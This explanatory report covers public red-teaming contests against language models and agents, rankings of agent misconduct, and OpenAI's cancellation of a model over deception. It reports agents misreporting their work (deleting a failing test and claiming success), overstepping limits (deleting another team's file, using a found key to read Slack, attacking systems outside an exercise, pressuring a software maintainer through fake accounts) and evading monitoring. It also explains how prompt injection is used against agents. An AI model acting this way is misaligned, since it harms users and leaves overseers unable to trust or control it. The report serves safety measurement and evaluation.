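An earlier exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, described it as the first public event of its kind. According to the organisers' announcement on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people took part. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. KQED reported that participants earned 20 points for getting a model to make false claims about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group of people.

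The event lasted two and a half days and produced over 17,000 conversations on 21 topics, according to the organisers' later report, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Spread evenly across the eight models, that is about 100 conversations per model on each topic, which is enough to find common faults but too few to rank the models on rare ones.

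*What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that researchers at Humane Intelligence, one of the groups behind the event, considered public red teaming a useful way to gauge a model's shortcomings but no substitute for other measures. They also noted that the event covered only text. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, the goal of the following year's contest was to find major flaws that the model's documentation did not mention.

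### The agent contest of 2025

Gray Swan held its first contest in September 2024, when most AI products were chatbots. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that contestants got some models to break their rules within minutes, and usually got even the best-protected ones to do so within about a day.

The contest of March and April 2025 tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. An agent that breaks a rule can spend someone's money or delete their files. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Gray Swan set up 44 simulated workplaces, ran each with 22 different models, and hid the models' names. In each workplace, the agent had a job, tools and rules, and the participant had to bring about a forbidden result. In one, the agent sold insulin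 with a legal price cap of $35 a vial, and the participant had to make it charge ten times as much.

There were four kinds of violation: leaking confidential information, adopting a goal that conflicts with the safety rules, producing prohibited content, and taking a prohibited action. Participants could attack by chatting with the agent or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the agent reads while it works, such as a web page.

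An AI system judged each claimed success within moments, and participants could appeal to human experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the main sponsor. It also helped calibrate the automated judge and reviewed appeals by hand, according to Gray Swan (2025), while its American counterpart served as co-judge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers added to the prize money, which totaled $171,800 for 161 winners. Participants won prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario. They could also win by reporting refusals of harmless requests, which kept a model that refused everything from looking perfectly secure.

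Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and some 62,000 of them succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. The top five participants each had 924 different successes, which is 22 models times 42 scenarios, so they had probably broken everything that counted towards the total. Gray Swan ranked these five by speed.

The table shows seven of the 22 models, with figures from Gray Swan.

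| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% |
| o3-mini, with more reasoning | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% |

### What successes, rates and failures prove

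If the judge was right, a single successful attack proves that the fault exists. The same attack may not work every time, because a model's answers vary by chance, but an attacker can try again.

A low success rate also gives less protection when attackers can try repeatedly. Participants needed about 68 attempts per success against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 against Llama 3.3 70B. If each attempt on Claude had an independent 1.47 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 77 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9853^100). Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from their failures, which further improves their chances.

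The success rate depends on who is attacking. Suppose ten experts each succeed in one attempt out of ten, a rate of 10 per cent. If 90 beginners join, each making as many attempts as an expert but succeeding once in 100, the rate falls to 1.9 per cent although the model is the same. Language matters too, because a crowd that speaks only English can miss easier attacks in other languages. In a contest that Singapore's government ran in 2026, getting a model to reveal protected information took about an hour in English and no time at all in Khmer, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026).

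The success rate also depends on how one counts. The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts come to about 3.5 per cent, but Zou and colleagues also report an average of 12.7 per cent, which must use a different denominator or way of averaging. By that measure, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct ones 5.7 per cent.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of success rates are unsound for such reasons. They liken the mistake to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Two success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same thing, with the same kinds of attack and the same definition of success, and if the judge applies that definition accurately.

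Within one Gray Swan contest, these conditions hold fairly well. Every model faces the same scenarios and judge, and hidden names stop participants from targeting a particular company. But participants still choose where to spend their time. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when participants had already practised their attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have raised the success rate of attacks against it.

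Failed attacks are the weakest evidence from these contests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest with 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 13 models. An attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, gave its user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded.

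It had received about 12,000 attempts, an average of about 320 per scenario. A model that breaks a rule once in 100 attempts would still withstand 320 attempts about 4 per cent of the time, so a model with no violations in a scenario could still have a true violation rate of nearly 1 per cent. This calculation covers only attacks like those already tried. For several other models in the contest, attacks began to succeed more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone had found an effective approach and reused it. The attackers' earlier failures had made those models look safer than they were.

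### Attacks that carry over, and whether size helps

Many attacks work on more than one model. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks in the 2025 contest did so, depending on the model. A company can therefore be exposed to an attack developed against a competitor's product.

Attacks transfer mostly from strong models to weaker ones. After the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Of the attacks that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A test made from attacks on weak models is therefore a poor measure of a strong model's security. Only 2.5 per cent of the 2,679 attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but this probably understates its vulnerability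 because most of them came from the weaker models.

Larger models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Zou and colleagues describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times the size of GPT-4o, yet attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate against both. Llama 3.1 405B was only slightly harder to break than a Llama model about a sixth of its size. Letting a model reason for longer also made little difference. Attacks succeeded slightly less often against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and slightly more often against o3-mini.

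In the later contest, models with higher scores on the science test GPQA tended to be a little more robust, with a correlation of −0.31 between score and attack success rate. Thirteen models are too few to tell whether that reflects a real link or chance. Within the Claude family, the attack success rate fell as ability rose, from 1.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.5 per cent for the largest. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the developer's training methods matter more than general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85 per cent on GPQA, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often.

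### The contests of 2026

Gray Swan repeated the injection contest five times between January and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In October, Gray Swan rebuilt the site and opened its best-funded contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. By early December, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 contests, 147 models and 8.5 million conversations since 2024.

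In a contest in late November, attack success rates on 24 models ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The difference between the 0.3 per cent and the 1.47 per cent recorded in spring 2025 does not establish progress, because the scenarios and participants had changed. Comparing the two rates therefore does not meet the test that Chouldechova and colleagues propose.

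The crowd may be getting weaker relative to the models. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original site was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to keep attracting newcomers. If newcomers don't replace the experts, attack success rates could fall even if the models don't improve.

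### What happens to the results

Gray Swan built a benchmark called ART (Agent Red Teaming) from 4,700 of the successful attacks in the 2025 contest. Zou and colleagues ran it on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios after one attack per scenario, and most broke them in nearly every scenario after 10 to 100 attacks. These rates are far higher than the contest's because the benchmark leaves out the attempts that failed.

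Gray Swan keeps the attacks private, but the developers that co-sponsored the 2025 contest received all the attack data. After the later contest, developers received the attacks on their own models and on open models, while the British and American government institutes received everything. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks, none of which worked on any closed model. This keeps working attacks away from criminals, but it also prevents outsiders from checking most of the results.

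Developers have begun to cite this work in their safety reports. The *Beam Model Technical Report* has a section on the injection contests, and Dziemian and colleagues note that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 used Gray Swan's automated attacker. CAISI plans to use the contest data to improve its own tests, according to its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

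It is harder to establish whether the contests have led to fixes. Fredrikson says developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Neither observation shows that contest data caused the improvement. Developers can train on known attacks, so a new contest tests a fix better than rerunning old attacks does, if skilled people still enter.

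### Limits of an open contest

The later contest gave attackers advantages they would not usually have. They could read the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and Gray Swan asked some developers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack. That bound holds only for attackers of similar skill, and a criminal group with more time or better methods could exceed it. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent is worrying for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day.

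Gray Swan also depends on the companies it tests. They sponsor its prizes and buy its services, and it sells software that protects agents from the attacks its contests reveal. At the developers' request, it kept seven of the 22 models in the 2025 results anonymous, so buyers could not find out whether the model they were using was one of the seven. Some of the models were unreleased at the time, so their developers could act on the results before launch, but the contest did not require them to.

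Open contests are least suitable for testing the most serious dangers. If a contest asked for working instructions for a biological weapon, a successful participant would have them, and so might anyone who read the entry. The judge would need specialist knowledge to tell whether the instructions worked. Fredrikson told Kahn that the public site offers only models with their safeguards on. For tests without safeguards, Gray Swan runs private contests with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

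Smaller teams can put the same effort into testing each model for such misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks. This cost is in some ways more informative than a crowd's success rate, which falls when beginners join in.

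These contests measure what an agent does when someone is trying to mislead it. An agent can also break rules while working for an honest user, and Gray Swan tracks this separately by counting how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

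## The Arena Alignment Index: scoring agent misconduct from public use

In October 2026 Arena, the company behind the largest voting site, ranked 27 models by how well they behaved as agents while doing tasks for its visitors. This ranking, the Arena Alignment Index, is based on recordings of about 90,000 sessions instead of votes. Two months later Gray Swan published a ranking based on scenarios designed to elicit cheating from agents. Grok 4.7 was among the best models in Arena's ranking but second from last in Gray Swan's.

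### From votes to recorded sessions

Arena opened Agent Mode on 4 June 2026. A visitor gives an agent a whole job, such as fixing a program or researching a market, and the agent works through it with tools. In one week, visitors set 160,480 tasks, and the agents made about 2 million tool calls.

Comparing two drafts of a letter takes a minute, but few people would check two versions of a large program. Agent Arena, the ranking that opened with Agent Mode, therefore follows one agent at a time. Arena (2026) describes the five signals it first used:

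- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaint
- whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it
- how many attempts the agent needed to recover from a faulty command
- whether the agent called a tool that does not exist.

The site picks the model for each session at random. If users chose for themselves, people with the hardest jobs might choose the strongest models, which would then look worse than they are. With random assignment, Arena can estimate a model's effect by subtraction:

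effect of model k = average result with k − average result across all models

If users approve 70 per cent of tasks done by one model, and the average across all models is 62 per cent, the model's effect on that signal is +8 percentage points. Arena corrects for some models appearing more often than others, gives recent sessions more weight, and averages the effects across the five signals. By 13 August the ranking drew on 1,793,983 sessions with 49 models, according to Arena (2026).

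Three of the five signals depend on how the user reacts, so this ranking shares a weakness with votes. A user may approve a program because the agent claims to have tested it, even if it ran no tests. Arena saw similar behavior in its recordings, where agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete. It calls this "bluffing".

### What the Alignment Index counts

The Alignment Index, which Arena published on 8 October, scores three kinds of misconduct. An unauthorised action is one the user did not permit, such as deleting files. False attribution is crediting a statement or decision to the wrong source, such as saying the user approved a change when they did not. Deceptive completion is presenting unfinished or unchecked work as done.

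*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of deceptive completion from the research group Transluce's study of 8,600 coding sessions. An agent that had to convert a set of software tests to a new format deleted one that was failing, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a green tick.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 87.9 on the Index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 83.2 and Grok 4.7 scored 82.7. Arena (2026) reports that alignment improved between model generations, but that even the leading models still fail in important ways. Agents took an unauthorised action in about one in eight sessions of 20 or more messages.

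Longer sessions give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every message carried the same independent risk, a failure in one of every eight 20-message sessions would mean a risk of about 0.7 per cent per message. A five-message session would then go wrong about 3 per cent of the time. Long sessions may also involve harder jobs, or become long because the user is trying to repair damage, so the true figure for short sessions could be lower.

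Zhang found severe overselling of success in about 2 per cent of sessions and severe evasion of oversight in about another 2 per cent. Those figures cover sessions of any length and exclude milder cases, so they are compatible with Arena's figure of one in eight.

Both studies examined a known number of sessions, so they can report rates. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported online, including 622 destructive actions, but it can't give a rate because nobody knows how many sessions passed without a complaint. A popular agent will also attract more reports than an obscure one, even if it behaves better.

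### How labelling errors affect the scores

Transluce used AI judges with detailed instructions to decide whether each session contained misconduct. Software probably does most of this judging, because one person would need about eight working years to read 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each.

Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating. Arena reported in September that AI judges prefer their own answers 70 per cent more often than humans do. Although that finding is about answer quality rather than rule-breaking, it is a good reason not to let a company's model judge the same company's agents.

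When misconduct is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can distort the results. Suppose that 1 per cent of an agent's sessions contain a deception, and that the judge catches 90 per cent of these but also flags 2 per cent of honest sessions. It will flag 2.9 per cent of all sessions, and more than two thirds of those flags will be wrong. If a second agent deceives users twice as often, the judge will flag 3.8 per cent of its sessions, which is only about 30 per cent more than for the first agent.

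A recording shows whether an agent ran the tests it claims to have run. It is harder to label an action correctly as authorised or unauthorised, because that may depend on what the user meant by an instruction such as "clean up this folder".

The summary Arena published with the ranking doesn't give a scoring formula or an error rate for the labels. The scores alone do not show how often each model misbehaved, because a model could lose points for many small faults or a few serious ones. That difference would matter to a buyer. The half-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is too small to mean much without a margin of error.

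### Gray Swan's tempting scenarios

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, brings together 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) describes the set-up in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

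OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 per cent of runs, and three more OpenAI models had the next-lowest rates. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 per cent. Rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0 to 19.5 per cent, and those for the four open-weight models from 16.6 to 44.1 per cent. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

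Gray Swan calculates these figures by averaging over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The first model has a fault that its developer could find and fix, while the second is slightly unreliable in every scenario. The margins of error are also wide because there are so few scenarios. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the model may or may not cheat more than GPT-6.2 Astra, but it clearly cheats less than Grok 4.7.

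The order changes with the kind of test. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting indirect prompt injection.

### Why the two rankings disagree

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 are half a point apart on Arena's Index, but Grok cheated about 12 times as often as Claude in Gray Swan's scenarios.

Much of this could be because ordinary jobs seldom offer a tempting shortcut. If one job in 100 does, an agent that takes the shortcut half the time will cheat in 0.5 per cent of its sessions, and an agent that takes it 4 per cent of the time will cheat in 0.04 per cent. The first agent is far less trustworthy, but labelling errors could easily hide a difference of less than half a percentage point.

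The two rankings also measure different conduct. The Index includes false statements to the user, while Gray Swan looks for cheating on tasks. They overlap, since deleting another team's file would probably count as misconduct in both. But an agent could resist every shortcut in Gray Swan's scenarios and still tell users that it had checked something when it hadn't.

Evaluation awareness may also make Gray Swan's figures too low for the models best at recognising tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids this problem by using real sessions, and Arena's recordings avoid it too.

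How often an agent cheats also depends on its surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Cheating rates for agents working alone, as in most of Arena's sessions, may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave in a team.

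Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which each model got $500, a vending machine and one year to make as much money as it could. All three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Claude had a low rate of cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios but still deceived suppliers when bargaining for profit.

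### What 3,300 sessions can reveal

If Arena divided its 90,000 sessions evenly, each of the 27 models would have about 3,300. Even if a reviewer found no case of a serious failure, such as wiping a customer's database, in one model's sessions, the failure could still happen. The number of sessions limits how rare the reviewer can conclude it is.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, which is close to 3/n when p is small. For 3,300 sessions, that is about 1 in 1,100. An agent with this failure rate would fail about 900 times in a million sessions.

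A clean record would have to be much longer to rule out rarer failures:

| Highest failure rate to be ruled out | Sessions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,100 | 3,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

The third row requires more than three times as many sessions as the whole Index contains, all with one model. Even the 1.8 million sessions that Agent Arena had recorded by mid-August average only about 37,000 for each of its 49 models, enough for a limit of about 1 in 12,000.

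These limits assume that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer misses half of them, a clean record in 3,300 sessions only shows that the rate is below about 1 in 550. The limits also assume that the sessions resemble the work the agent will do later. Someone trying an agent on a free website may give it a copy of a database, or none at all, so the record is weak evidence of what the agent would do with the real one.

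Comparing models on rare failures is even harder. If one model fails once in 1,000 sessions and another once in 2,000, then in 3,300 sessions each, the first should fail about three times and the second about twice, and chance could easily reverse that order.

Staged scenarios need far fewer runs because every run contains the temptation. An agent that takes a particular shortcut half the time has a 97 per cent chance of being caught at least once in five runs. If the opportunity to take that shortcut arose in only one ordinary job in 100, a reviewer would need almost 700 sessions for the same chance of catching it. But a staged test can only contain temptations that its designers thought of, so it can miss unplanned situations that arise with real users.

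Repeated runs also show whether an agent behaves consistently. A user who gives an agent access to important files needs it to behave well every time. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* compares how often agents solve a task at least once in several attempts with how often they solve it every time, and finds a substantial gap in all models. An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33 per cent chance of succeeding in all five.

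### Do better scores just mean more capable models?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of many ability tests into one capability score for each of several dozen models, then checked how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including those on TruthfulQA. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. Scores on other benchmarks, such as one that measures harmful behaviour in text adventures, did not rise with ability.

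The Alignment Index could be open to the same objection, because an agent that finishes its work has no failure to hide. Suppose agent A fails at 10 per cent of its tasks and hides a fifth of those failures, while agent B fails at 40 per cent and hides a tenth. A deceives its user in 2 per cent of tasks and B in 4 per cent, so A gets the better score, although B is more honest about its failures. Reporting the share of failures that each agent admits would separate honesty from skill.

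Newer models score better on the Index, but they are also generally more capable, so the improvement between generations doesn't show whether the Index measures something other than capability. Comparing models from the same period would be more informative. Claude Opus 5.5 scores +20.35 per cent on the Agent Arena performance ranking and GPT-6.1 Sol scores +13.72, yet GPT-6.1 Sol has the higher alignment score. The Index therefore doesn't just reproduce the performance ranking, but two models are far too few to estimate how closely alignment and performance scores are related.

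In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents break rules to reach a target, and found that stronger reasoning did not ensure fewer violations. The UK AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

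### Who pays for the rankings

Arena sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks. This business reached $100 million in annualised revenue in eight months, according to Arena (2026), and investors have valued the company at $3.1 billion. Arena argues that the paid work funds free public testing. Agents are expensive to run, and Arena's median cost for a task with Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting was $6.17. Yupp, a rival site where people compared models, has closed, which leaves the public more dependent on Arena.

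Sacra argues that neutrality is part of Arena's business model, because developers would value its evaluations less if they thought companies could buy a higher rank. This gives Arena a strong reason not to favour one customer over another, especially as the losing company would probably complain. Arena has less reason to avoid being lenient towards all of them. If it defined misconduct so narrowly that every model scored above 95, no customer would lose its place, but the public would be misled. The Index doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the industry, though, since Arena chose to publish the one-in-eight figure.

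Gray Swan sells services to the developers it tests. According to Faisal, it pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and the four models that cheated least were all OpenAI's. This makes outside checks more valuable, though it is not evidence of favouritism. Gray Swan publishes free results for each model and environment, but outsiders cannot rerun the tests because the items are private.

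Arena would struggle to publish its full agent recordings, because they can contain users' private files and business plans. It could let outside reviewers label a random sample of sessions in confidence and publish how often they agreed with the original labels. The sample should include sessions the original judge did not flag, since checking only flagged sessions would reveal false alarms but none of the misconduct the judge missed.

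## The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra release: what formal safety evaluation does

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its own tests had found that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what people had asked it to do. OpenAI stopped the model before any customer had it, whereas users exposed the problem with the 2025 GPT-4o update after its release.

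### Why OpenAI cancelled the model

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) takes its title from the company's explanation that the model fell short on safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its original task without checking back for directions.

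Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain named two evaluations on which the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. One concerned authorised scope, meaning the actions the user has allowed, and the other concerned how the model reported what it had done. The two faults are worse together, because a user who isn't told that an agent emailed a client without permission may not know to apologise to the client.

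Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, adds that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better at working without human help. People would therefore have left it alone for longer and relied more on its reports.

OpenAI itself decided to cancel the release, based on its own tests. It had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so the comparison effectively checked whether the new model behaved worse than one customers already had. That standard is easy to apply, but it is lenient if the older model behaved badly.

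### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

In a system card, a developer describes how it tested a model and what it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor and includes tests of scope and reporting, along with the other parts of a formal evaluation.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

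In early August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that it was Critical.

The testing ran into two familiar problems with benchmarks. Astra saturated ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, by scoring 100 per cent, and OpenAI was also worried about contamination. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports that Astra did far better on these than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. Experts then assessed Astra against a browser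 and an operating system with extra protection.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra anyway, with stronger safeguards, so reaching the threshold triggered precautions, not a ban. But the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, although it had just released a model with the highest rating for cyber ability.

### Testing how the model behaves

One of the scope tests followed a real incident. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face's systems during testing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI then took some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises in which the model has to retrieve a hidden text. It planted a second hidden text in a nearby system that the model had no permission to attack.

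GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden system in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest effort setting and without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the problems legitimately. OpenAI warns that this result is weak evidence about other tasks, since the test involves only two planted services and one unusual kind of work.

OpenAI gave the models questions that required a web search while the search tool was broken, and counted how often the final answer failed to mention this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. Sol also made misleading claims four times as often as Astra on coding tasks that OpenAI had picked to tempt models into dishonesty, such as claiming to have checked something they had not.

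Other tests took place in simulated offices with email, web browsers and sales software. The instructions were ambiguous, but every task had a safe solution. This table shows how often the models did something they should not have done, first without and then with a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user for approval:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Sol with policy | Astra with policy |
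|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy cut the older model's rate of unauthorised transactions by four fifths. Astra's overall rate was already low without the policy and fell only slightly with it, and its data leaks did not become less frequent. Users get the policy by default, so the last two columns are closer to what they would see, although OpenAI made the tasks harder than ordinary office work.

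#### Replaying employees' tasks

To estimate how the new model would behave in more ordinary work, OpenAI used 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It removed the last reply from each conversation and had the new model write a replacement. Another AI system simulated the responses of the model's tools, so the model's actions could not affect real systems. An automated monitor then rated any misconduct from 1 to 4.

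A rating of 3 means a reasonable user would not have expected the action and would strongly object to it. In one such case, an employee asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did, so the lower total hides worse behavior in one area that matters for security.

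The simulation was fairly realistic. When an AI judge compared an original reply with Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time. If the two had been indistinguishable, the rate would have been 50 per cent.

### Testing the safeguards

OpenAI attacks its own models to see whether they can be made to give harmful help. In one test, an automated attacker adapts its approach to the model's answers over several messages, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

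The number of attempts also matters for hidden instructions in web pages and emails. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of these attacks. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from its contests and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.0 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the 0.21 per cent chance of success that OpenAI measured, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, so Gray Swan's attacks must also have been more effective individually.

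Some safeguards apply before release because a model can do damage inside the company that built it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated test environments for the research stage, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and further protections for release. Before employees could use Astra widely as a coding agent, it had to pass an alignment test, which measures how well a model's behavior matches what people intend. A monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work if necessary. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitoring when instructed to try in tests.

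### What outside testers found

The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra after a serious incident in its own cybersecurity testing. In July 2026, models took unsanctioned actions during tests that the institute ran with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. Axios counts 19 such actions, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the others by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

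When the institute replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. But when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. So a questionnaire about right and wrong would have been a poor way to predict its behavior. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behavior had improved.

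For Astra, the institute simulated everything, including the internet. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

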